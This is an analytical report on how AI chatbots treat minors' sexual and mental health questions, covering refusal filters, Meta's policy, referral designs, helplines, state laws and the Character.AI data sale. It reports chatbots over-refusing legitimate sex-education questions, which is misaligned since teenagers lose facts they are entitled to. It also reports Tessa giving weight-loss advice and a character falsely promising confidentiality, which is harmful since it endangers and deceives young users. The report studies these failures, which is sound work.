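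Other evidence shows how filters make such mistakes, but not how often. In one example from *MMDT* (2025), a set of tests for models that process images, the researchers asked Llama-3.2 for a short story about a doctor and a nurse based on a photograph, and it replied that it could not create sexually explicit content. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) compared how four models handled requests ranging from planning a romantic date to explicit scenes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost the same refusal to all of them, while another model sometimes played along with and sometimes refused equally explicit requests. The second pattern is worse for a teenager, because trying again might be enough to get past a refusal.

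Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) feared that software for removing "sexually explicit" images flags queer people's bodies whatever the context. Only four people discussed this example, which concerned social media rather than chatbots. But a text classifier trained on similar judgements could also associate queer people with explicit content. It might then block a girl's question about her girlfriend but allow the same question about a boyfriend.

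### Meta's ban on sexual health advice

Some refusals are company policy. In February 2026, Mother Jones published leaked Meta rules that forbid the company's chatbots from giving users under 18 "content that provides advice or opinion about sexual health", according to KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* (2026). The banned subjects include puberty, periods, contraception, consent and preventing infections, as quoted in Flanders' *Amid lawsuits, is Meta trying to protect minors from abortion content?* The rules also ban telling a minor where to get an abortion.

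Meta disputes this account, saying its chatbots give teenagers factual information on sexual health and withhold only advice and opinions. That distinction is hard to apply to real questions. A 16-year-old who asks what she should do to avoid HIV needs both the fact that condoms reduce the risk and the advice to use one. A model trained on these rules would probably refuse some factual questions as well, and it would have little to offer a girl whose boyfriend gets angry when she says no.

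Within about a year, Meta replaced rules that allowed "sensual" chats with children with rules that restrict explanations of puberty. Neither set distinguished sexual content from sexual health information. No published test has measured how often Meta's chatbots now refuse teenagers' questions about sexual health.

### The test that nobody has published

No study covered here gives a failure rate for minors' sexual health questions by model and stated age. The accuracy studies used adults' questions or gave no age. MinorBench used children's questions but counted refusals as successes. The *JAMA Network Open* study included a sexual assault case but combined it with two other problems in its main results. *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights*, a 2026 review, found that research on whether chatbots work as sexual health educators is limited.

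*SAFE-Teen* (2026) is a good model for the missing test. It simulated teenagers in mental health conversations and varied how much the teenagers disclosed, whether they accepted help and whether they pushed back when the chatbot set a limit. Failures fell from 43.3% to 24.9% when the chatbots had instructions on dealing with teenagers. The conversations were otherwise matched, so the researchers could attribute the improvement to the instructions.

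A sexual health version could start with questions collected from teenagers, school nurses and helplines, and change one detail at a time:

| Detail | Versions | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Age | None given, 13, 15, 17, 25 | Whether the chatbot withholds facts from minors |
| Partner | Boyfriend, girlfriend | Whether it treats gay teenagers differently |
| Place | Abortion legal, abortion banned | Whether it withholds information about legal care |
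| Wording | Medical terms, slang | Whether certain words trigger a refusal |

The testers should use the finished product on teenage accounts and repeat each question in new chats. Sexual health clinicians would score the replies against a list of facts that each answer needs, and report sexual content, false statements, missing facts and refusals separately. The test set would also need requests that the chatbot should refuse, such as romantic roleplay, to detect a chatbot that answers everything.

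The test would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two refusal rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each age group needs about this many independent questions:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If chatbots refused 5% of the questions from adults and 10% of those from 15-year-olds, *n* would be about 430. Using the same questions for both ages would probably reduce that number. Either way, the 10 and 20 questions in the recent studies are far too few. A company or a university could easily test enough.

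### Stricter blocking or better answers

Some people who want stricter filters are mainly worried about sexual roleplay and other dangerous conversations. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal urged Meta to shut down any chatbot capable of sexual or romantic conversations with minors, according to Storyboard18. Senator Edward Markey (2025) wanted Meta to keep minors off its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots were safe. Common Sense Media (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI, after finding that it encouraged talk of self-harm and other dangers. A ban on minors would also keep them from getting facts about contraception from the chatbots, though none of these demands was aimed at that information.

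Anti-abortion groups object to chatbots providing abortion information. Students for Life (2026) complained that ChatGPT named organisations that post abortion pills and suggested ways around Alabama's law, and argued that easy access lets abusive men secretly give pregnant partners the pills. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, objected to replies that helped a young girl plan an abortion without her parents' knowledge. Flanders, who writes for an anti-abortion outlet, called Meta's restrictions a positive move and said that Planned Parenthood, a large provider of contraception and abortion, has a financial interest in winning teenagers' trust.

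Sexual health and digital rights groups see the same restrictions as harmful. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a network of reproductive health organisations, called Meta's policy censorship. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that Meta would direct teenagers to suicide prevention or eating disorder support but not to information about safe abortion. TheHub.news points out that minors in New York can legally have an abortion without their parents' consent, so a blanket rule withholds information about legal care. Women on Web's *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* reports that people living under restrictive laws already find the organisation's abortion service through ChatGPT, and warns that censorship could prevent this.

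These groups do not trust chatbots much either. If/When/How, a legal support group, warns that AI tools still get abortion information wrong, which can delay care or increase someone's legal risk. Action Canada advises people to treat a chatbot as a starting point and check the answer with a clinic or a reliable website. In their view, the remedy for a poor answer is a better answer and a referral, neither of which a refusal provides.

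The Daily Wire's example raises a serious objection to answering every question in full. A very young girl who is pregnant may have been abused, and advice on keeping the pregnancy secret could protect the abuser. But a refusal would not alert any adult, and it would leave her with less information. A careful reply would ask whether she is safe and whether anyone is pressuring her, explain which symptoms need urgent medical care, and help her find a doctor or another adult she can trust. People who believe abortion is wrong will still object if the reply also explains how to get one, and measuring how often filters fail cannot settle that disagreement.

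The case for blocking facts about puberty, infections, contraception and consent is much weaker. Flanders's argument about Planned Parenthood concerns who benefits when teenagers learn these facts, and she offers no evidence that a correct answer harms them. OpenAI's ChatGPT rules for minors, which forbid romantic roleplay but allow sex education, also suggest that a company can block one without the other.

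## Whether minors should be sent to specialist services instead

A specialist service is a helpline, clinic, counselling service or purpose-built tool for young people's mental or sexual health. Campaigners, clinicians and chatbot companies all want minors in trouble to reach one, but disagree about whether a chatbot should answer the minor's question first.

### Four policies

Suppose a 14-year-old girl writes, "started cutting again. its not that bad, i just want to know how to stop". The company could follow any of four policies.

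| Policy | What she would get | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bar minors | No chatbot | Identifying her as a minor |
| Refuse and redirect | A short refusal and a helpline number | Recognising the topic |
| Answer and refer | Advice on coping with the urge and telling an adult, plus a helpline number | Recognising the danger and writing a safe answer |
| Hand over | A live chat with a trained person | Recognising the danger, her consent, and a service with room for her |

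Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in 2025, but not from the whole service. In August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots to redirect teenagers rather than discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with them. OpenAI's models answer questions and also refer users to outside help. Planned Parenthood's sexual health chatbot, Roo, offers a live chat with a health educator when it can't answer a question.

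Whether a chatbot answers minors or refuses and refers them to specialist services, it needs a filter that recognises the topic. If a teenager only hints at suicide and the filter misses it, the chatbot neither refuses nor refers them. A refusal policy would therefore mostly prevent harmful answers to explicit messages, which chatbots already handle fairly well, and would do little for teenagers who don't say they are in danger. Banning minors from chatbots avoids this weakness but relies on age checks that a child can often pass by entering a false birth year.

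Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, an assessment made with Stanford's Brainstorm lab, takes one of the strictest positions. It recommends that teenagers not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support, and that companies either disable these uses for teenagers or build ways to escalate cases, follow up on them and intervene in crises.

The Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, takes a less absolute position in *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. It wants developers to enforce age restrictions and argues that AI should never replace human connection or clinical support. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association also advised against relying on chatbots for psychological treatment.

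None of these positions rules out a chatbot that explains what depression is or how to find a counsellor. Common Sense Media found that chatbots could give accurate facts about conditions and treatments. The positions differ mainly on what should happen when a teenager asks about their own problem.

### How a crisis referral works

A helpline number can appear in the model's reply or in a banner that a classifier triggers. The banner is more predictable because its wording does not depend on what the model writes.

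To show the right helpline number, the app needs the user's country, which it can estimate from an internet address or account settings and then look up in a directory of helplines. Anthropic uses a directory from ThroughLine, a company that lists services in more than 170 countries. Without a directory, a model might give an American number to a girl in Dublin, or recommend a helpline that has closed.

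A referral also does not correct a dangerous answer beside it. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that some of the harmful answers in the Center for Countering Digital Harm's 2026 test came with crisis resources.

Nobody appears to have published the share of teenagers who contact a helpline after a chatbot suggests it. This is a serious gap, because a referral that nobody follows is little better than a refusal. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT gave some kind of resource in 74% of the cases that needed one. If, hypothetically, a fifth of teenagers followed such a referral, about 15 in every 100 who needed help would contact a service. Referring every teenager who needed help would add only five more, while keeping the referral rate at 74% and doubling the share who follow through would add 15.

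Companies could measure part of this by counting how many people click the link in a banner, though that would miss anyone who dials the number on another phone. Helplines could also ask callers whether a chatbot referred them.

### What trained people can do

The best-documented helpline here is Text About It, a free text service that the Irish youth charity spunout runs day and night. spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026) covers the service from its launch in June 2020 to June 2025. Volunteers with about 34 hours of training answer the messages, and clinical staff supervise them in real time. They reassess the risk throughout each conversation.

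The staff can also act outside the conversation. Over the five years, they arranged 2,922 emergency interventions, about one for every 86 conversations, and sent 1,303 legally required safeguarding reports to Ireland's child protection agency, about one for every 190. Unlike ChatGPT's alerts, these reports can protect a child from a dangerous parent.

According to spunout, 30,087 people contacted the service with thoughts of suicide, and its team "safely de-escalated" 90% of those conversations, meaning that the immediate risk fell and the person identified some next steps. This is encouraging, but the service judged the outcomes itself, and the figure doesn't show how people were a week later. There is also no comparison group, so some of them might have calmed down without help.

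In the service's surveys, 86% of respondents found the conversation helpful and 87% felt that the volunteer was genuinely concerned about them. The surveys are voluntary, and the published age figures imply about 21,000 responses to 250,000 conversations. People who left angry or disappointed may have been less likely to respond. Counting those who declined to give their age, about 23% of respondents were 13 to 17, so most of this evidence concerns adults.

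The charity argues that AI systems are not designed to assess changing risk, manage a crisis or start a safeguarding intervention. This is partly out of date, since some mental health chatbots monitor risk and OpenAI can alert parents. But the company reviewer who decides whether to send an alert does not talk to the teenager, while a helpline volunteer can ask whether the teenager is alone, whether they are safe at home and who they trust.

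Confidentiality is another reason to prefer a specialist service. BACP, a British association of counsellors and psychotherapists, warns that information shared with AI lacks the protections of therapy. In its survey of nearly 3,000 therapists, 28% had heard from clients about unhelpful therapy guidance from AI. A therapist with dozens of clients would be included in that 28% after a single complaint, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the guidance was bad.

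Services staffed by people don't guarantee privacy either. A helpline may contact emergency services against a caller's wishes, and a nonprofit can mishandle data. In 2022, the American service Crisis Text Line stopped sharing anonymised conversation data with a for-profit company after public criticism. Before writing to a service, a teenager should be able to find out who may read the conversation and when the service would contact someone else.

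### Young people who arrive from chatbots

Some people follow a chatbot's referral. In May 2026, spunout reported a consistent rise in referrals from AI chatbots to text services, based on its own data and information from affiliated services in Britain, the United States and Canada, but it gave no number. Its published breakdown of how people heard about Text About It includes search engines, social media, professionals, family and school, but has no separate category for chatbots.

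The charity gave a more worrying account that October. Casey (2026) reported in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* that young people referred by chatbots were arriving "at a higher rate of distress". Staff needed longer to calm them, and called the emergency services when they could not.

This could mean that the filters are referring the right people. A chatbot is most likely to suggest a helpline when someone states a danger outright, so the people it refers should be more distressed than those who found the service through an advertisement.

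It could also mean that chatbots delay help. Common Sense Media argues that teenagers who feel supported by a chatbot may wait longer before telling a parent, counsellor or doctor, while their symptoms get worse. A teenager who confided in a chatbot for two months before receiving a helpline number would also be in greater distress when they contacted it.

Spunout's figures do not show which of these explanations is correct. Distress was rising among its users generally, with imminent-risk conversations up 29% and emergency interventions up 30% in a year. The service had also started accepting WhatsApp messages, in which people wrote at greater length. Asking new texters how long they had been discussing the problem with a chatbot would help show whether the chatbot had delayed them from contacting the service.

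### Whether helplines have room

Redirecting more teenagers would put pressure on services that rely on volunteers and public money. Text About It averaged 135 conversations a day, each taking about 21 minutes of volunteer time.

Suppose a chatbot had a million weekly users in Ireland and 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is OpenAI's worldwide estimate for ChatGPT.

| Share of the 1,500 people who contact the service | Extra conversations a week | Increase in workload |
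|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 16% |
| 30% | 450 | 48% |
| 100% | 1,500 | 159% |

The table is based on one conversation of usual length per person, although spunout says conversations with people who come from chatbots take longer. It also includes only users with explicit signs of suicidal planning. A company that redirected every teenager who mentioned anxiety, loneliness or body image would send many more people, most of them in much less danger, and someone in a crisis could wait longer for an answer as a result.

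The service has some spare capacity for emergencies. On its busiest day, during the pandemic in October 2020, it handled 654 conversations, nearly five times the average. A lasting increase in demand would be harder to manage because it would need more trained volunteers and supervisors. Spunout is asking for several years of guaranteed funding, so it has an interest in emphasising demand, but its concern about capacity is reasonable. A chatbot company that plans to refer large numbers of people to a helpline should warn the helpline first and could help pay for the extra staff.

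### Waiting, embarrassment and fear

The main argument against redirecting minors is that many teenagers have no better source of help. AJMC, a medical news publication, reported that four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. A researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) suggested that chatbots might help make up for the shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound. BACP instead wants the government to address the shortage by paying for more therapy.

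Waiting times are a stronger objection to referring someone for therapy than to giving them a helpline. Text About It connected 86% of texters to a volunteer in under five minutes, and 44% of its conversations began between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., when most clinics are closed. But it describes itself as a listening service that does not replace clinical care, so a girl with an eating disorder might talk to a volunteer the same night and still wait months for treatment.

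Opening hours can matter more for sexual health. If a 15-year-old asks about the morning-after pill on a Saturday evening and is referred to a clinic that doesn't open until Monday, help may come too late.

Embarrassment and fear of disclosure also keep teenagers away from services. In *Why young people are turning to AI for support*, MacDonald (2026), a psychotherapist in New Zealand, points out that a chatbot is available without a waiting list, does not look shocked and will not tell anyone's parents, although ChatGPT can now do so in some cases. *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health* (Moen, 2026) reports an American survey of people aged 12 to 21, in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

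A text line can overcome some of this reluctance. When spunout asked why people had contacted it, 25% wanted to talk to someone who did not know them, 18.3% were more comfortable texting about private matters than speaking, and 14% were too embarrassed to seek help in person or by phone. For 60%, it was the first time they had shared the problem. But these answers come only from people who sent a message, so they don't show how many others were too embarrassed or frightened to text a human.

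The service also reaches some groups poorly. Spunout acknowledges that gender-diverse people, disabled people and people with neurodevelopmental differences are underrepresented among its users. Of its texters, 21% were men and 70% were women. If vulnerable young people rely on chatbots more than others do, redirecting them could send them to services with less experience in helping them.

### How many minors already ask chatbots for support

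In a survey of 24,132 students in England, 2.7% had used AI for mental health support. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, and that AI seemed to supplement conventional help without replacing it.

Among the students who had used AI in this way, 55.9% found it helpful and 63.2% wanted more help. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some students must have both found it helpful and wanted more help. This result is more consistent with answering questions and also referring students to specialist services than with refusing to answer. But the helpfulness rating is weak evidence of safety, because a reply can feel helpful and still be dangerous, particularly when it agrees with someone who has an eating disorder.

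Other surveys have found far higher use. In Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, about one in four of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used chatbots for mental health support. In the American survey, the figure was 19.2%. ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* says this was up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier.

The two British results differ about ninefold, which is far too much to be explained by chance. The surveys probably measured different things, since one teenager might count a single question about exam stress as support while another counts only something like therapy. Among 100,000 teenagers, redirecting everyone who asked a chatbot for support would affect about 2,700 by one estimate and 25,000 by the other.

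Many of these young people already have some professional help. In the American survey, chatbot use was more common among those who had seen a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months. A helpline number may do little for a teenager who already has a therapist. The chatbot could ask who is already helping them and encourage them to tell that person what they just wrote.

### When a refusal is safer than an answer

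Opponents of refusal fear that teenagers who are refused an answer will turn to a worse source, such as a companion chatbot or an online forum that encourages self-harm. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but a simple model shows when refusals would do more harm than good.

Let *m* be the chance that the chatbot gives a harmful answer if it does answer. If it refuses instead, let *f* be the share of teenagers who contact the recommended service, *q* the share of the others who ask elsewhere, and *w* the chance that they get a harmful answer there. Refusing leads to fewer harmful answers if:

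(1 − *f*) × *q* × *w* < *m*

If 30% of refused teenagers contacted the specialist service, half of the rest asked elsewhere, and 40% of those who asked elsewhere got a harmful answer, then 14% of refused teenagers would get a harmful answer (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4). Refusing would be safer only if the chatbot gave harmful answers more than 14% of the time.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded inappropriately to 1.4% of single messages with a clear risk and in 14% of simulated conversations. Not all of those responses were necessarily harmful. With the invented figures, answering would be clearly better than referral for single messages and about equal to it for long conversations. The companion chatbots in the *JAMA Network Open* study responded appropriately to only 22% of simulated teenage emergencies, so the case for keeping minors away from them is much stronger.

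The model omits the benefits of a good answer and of talking to a trained person. A good answer matters most for questions about contraception or infections, where a chatbot can often give the teenager most of what they need. For someone in immediate danger, talking to a trained person matters more. This favours having the chatbot answer ordinary health questions in full and refer urgent cases to a person. The chatbot would keep responding until that person takes over, because ending the chat with a link could leave a teenager waiting alone for a volunteer.

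### Purpose-built tools

A purpose-built chatbot could avoid some of the problems of both helplines and general-purpose chatbots, because it is always available and its makers can restrict what it discusses. Existing tools differ greatly in how they restrict topics.

Planned Parenthood's chatbot Roo answers questions about sex, relationships and contraception. *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot*, by Liem, Casline and colleagues, explains that Roo recognises keywords in a question and selects a reply from a library that the organisation's educators wrote. If Roo has no suitable answer, it says so and offers other resources, including an anonymous live chat with an educator. Roo had about 640,000 sessions in 2023.

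Planned Parenthood's chatbot Roo only sends replies that people have written, so it cannot make up a medical fact. It can still send the wrong reply, and it can't answer questions its library doesn't cover. Liem and colleagues asked 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers to try Roo and discuss it online for a week. The teenagers thought it had too little transgender-specific content and that its conversations lacked depth. Planned Parenthood then added material, removed some assumptions about gender and explained more clearly what Roo's AI could and couldn't do. The study collected opinions and did not measure how often Roo fails.

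Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, took a less restrictive approach for a sexual well-being chatbot for women. A language model writes the replies using detailed medical rules and a collection of verified information. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports clinically inaccurate replies in 47 of 5,195 dialogues (0.90%) after about 3% of eligible users got access. The researchers, most of whom worked for Flo, judged none of these replies likely to cause major harm.

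The low inaccuracy rate partly reflects the chatbot's narrow subject. The chatbot was for women who had already used Flo's sexual wellness programme, and its rules required it to decline questions about symptoms and conditions outside that programme. In one example from the rules, a user asks how doctors diagnose endometriosis, a painful condition of the womb lining, and the approved reply refers the user to a healthcare provider without answering. A general-purpose chatbot might well have answered correctly, but the inaccuracy rate does not count the help users miss when the chatbot declines a question.

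The study also used a second language model, the Critic, to check the replies for problems. On artificial examples, it flagged 95.76% of the bad replies, and 84.16% of its flags were correct. On real conversations, it missed some inaccurate or potentially unsafe replies that clinicians found. McGee and colleagues concluded that clinicians still had to review real conversations, which would be expensive for a service with millions of users.

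The eating disorder chatbot Tessa shows how a purpose-built tool can become unsafe after testing. It originally used scripted replies, and a randomised trial with 700 women found that it slightly reduced their concerns about weight and shape. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, offered Tessa while preparing to close its human helpline. Users then reported that Tessa was giving weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the association withdrew it at the end of May.

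The company that hosted Tessa had added generative AI, so the chatbot could give replies that the original researchers had not written. In effect, the trial had tested a different product with the same name. The association went ahead with closing the helpline, which left people with neither service.

We have little evidence of how well mental health chatbots work for the teenagers who most need them. Orygen's *How effective is artificial intelligence (AI) in youth mental health interventions?* covers 13 chatbots tested with young people, 11 of them built for mental health. Many of the studies excluded people who had a diagnosis or severe symptoms or were already in treatment, and only two specifically recruited adolescents from clinical populations. A chatbot that helps mildly anxious students may not be safe for a suicidal 15-year-old, so companies should not rely on this evidence to refer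 a teenager in crisis to one.

### Laws on crisis protocols and proposals for bans

New York and California require some chatbots to have crisis protocols. Their laws apply to "AI companions", which Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes as systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by asking for and remembering past details. This description clearly covers a virtual boyfriend, but it is less clear whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot with a memory.

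New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users that they are not talking to a human.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has similar requirements and also makes companies publish their protocol. Companies that know a user is a minor must provide break reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Because these duties depend on the company knowing that the user is a minor, they give companies a reason not to find out a child's age, as the American rule on parental consent does.

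From July 2027, companies will have to tell California's suicide prevention office each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count alone won't measure how well detection works. The report would be more informative if it also included how many users followed the referral. Both laws require referrals for suicide and self-harm, so a company could comply without referring someone with an eating disorder.

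Other states regulate AI that claims to provide treatment. Nevada and Utah have laws on mental health chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government, and Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. These laws restrict what companies can sell as care, but they don't stop a teenager from asking a general-purpose chatbot about depression.

Some legislators want to bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. In October 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would impose such a ban nationally and require companies to verify users' ages. California's legislature had passed a bill that would have kept minors off companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that month because he feared its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors.

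His objection is somewhat persuasive for general-purpose chatbots. No company could guarantee that its chatbot would never give a harmful reply, so a strict reading of the bill might have cut teenagers off from homework help and sex education as well. The objection is less persuasive for chatbots designed mainly to act as romantic partners. A law could bar minors from such chatbots without restricting factual answers, but it would need a definition that companies can't avoid by calling the product a general assistant.

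### Character.AI's ban and its stored conversations

In October 2025, without waiting for a law, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Families had accused the company of contributing to teenagers' self-harm and suicides, and it settled several of those cases in early 2026.

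The restriction took effect on 24 November 2025 and did not remove minors from the service. In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General pointed out that minors could still use other features, including one called Stories. Leaving Stories open may be a reasonable compromise, because a structured story gives a child fewer chances to form a relationship with a character. The Attorney General still objected that the service lacked parental controls and adequate content filtering.

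Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its measures more conservative than those of its competitors. There appears to be no public evidence of where the excluded teenagers went. Some may have stopped using companion chatbots, and others may have lied about their age or moved to services with weaker filters.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the company would keep operating while it looked for a buyer, and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. The company says the licence gives Disney no access to user data.

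The users' conversations are for sale in a separate package. The investment firm Octave Advisors has offered $10 million for the app and its user data through a newly formed company, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). State attorneys general say the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The court scheduled an auction for 1 December.

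Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. They say Character.AI promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company argues that its privacy policy permits the transfer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The proposed deal depends on a court order that would allow the transfer of the conversations without asking users again.

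Chatbots had also given some users false assurances. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company stored the conversation, and the character had none of the legal and professional duties that would bind a real therapist to a similar promise.

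Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reported on 2 December that the court had ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent privacy expert, to review any sale of user data. The ombudsman will advise the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy. The court could then attach conditions, such as deleting minors' conversations or asking users for consent.

A ban on future chats does not affect conversations a company already has. When Character.AI excluded minors from open-ended chat, it could also have deleted their old conversations, except for any it had to keep as evidence in the lawsuits, and the deleted ones would not be for sale now.
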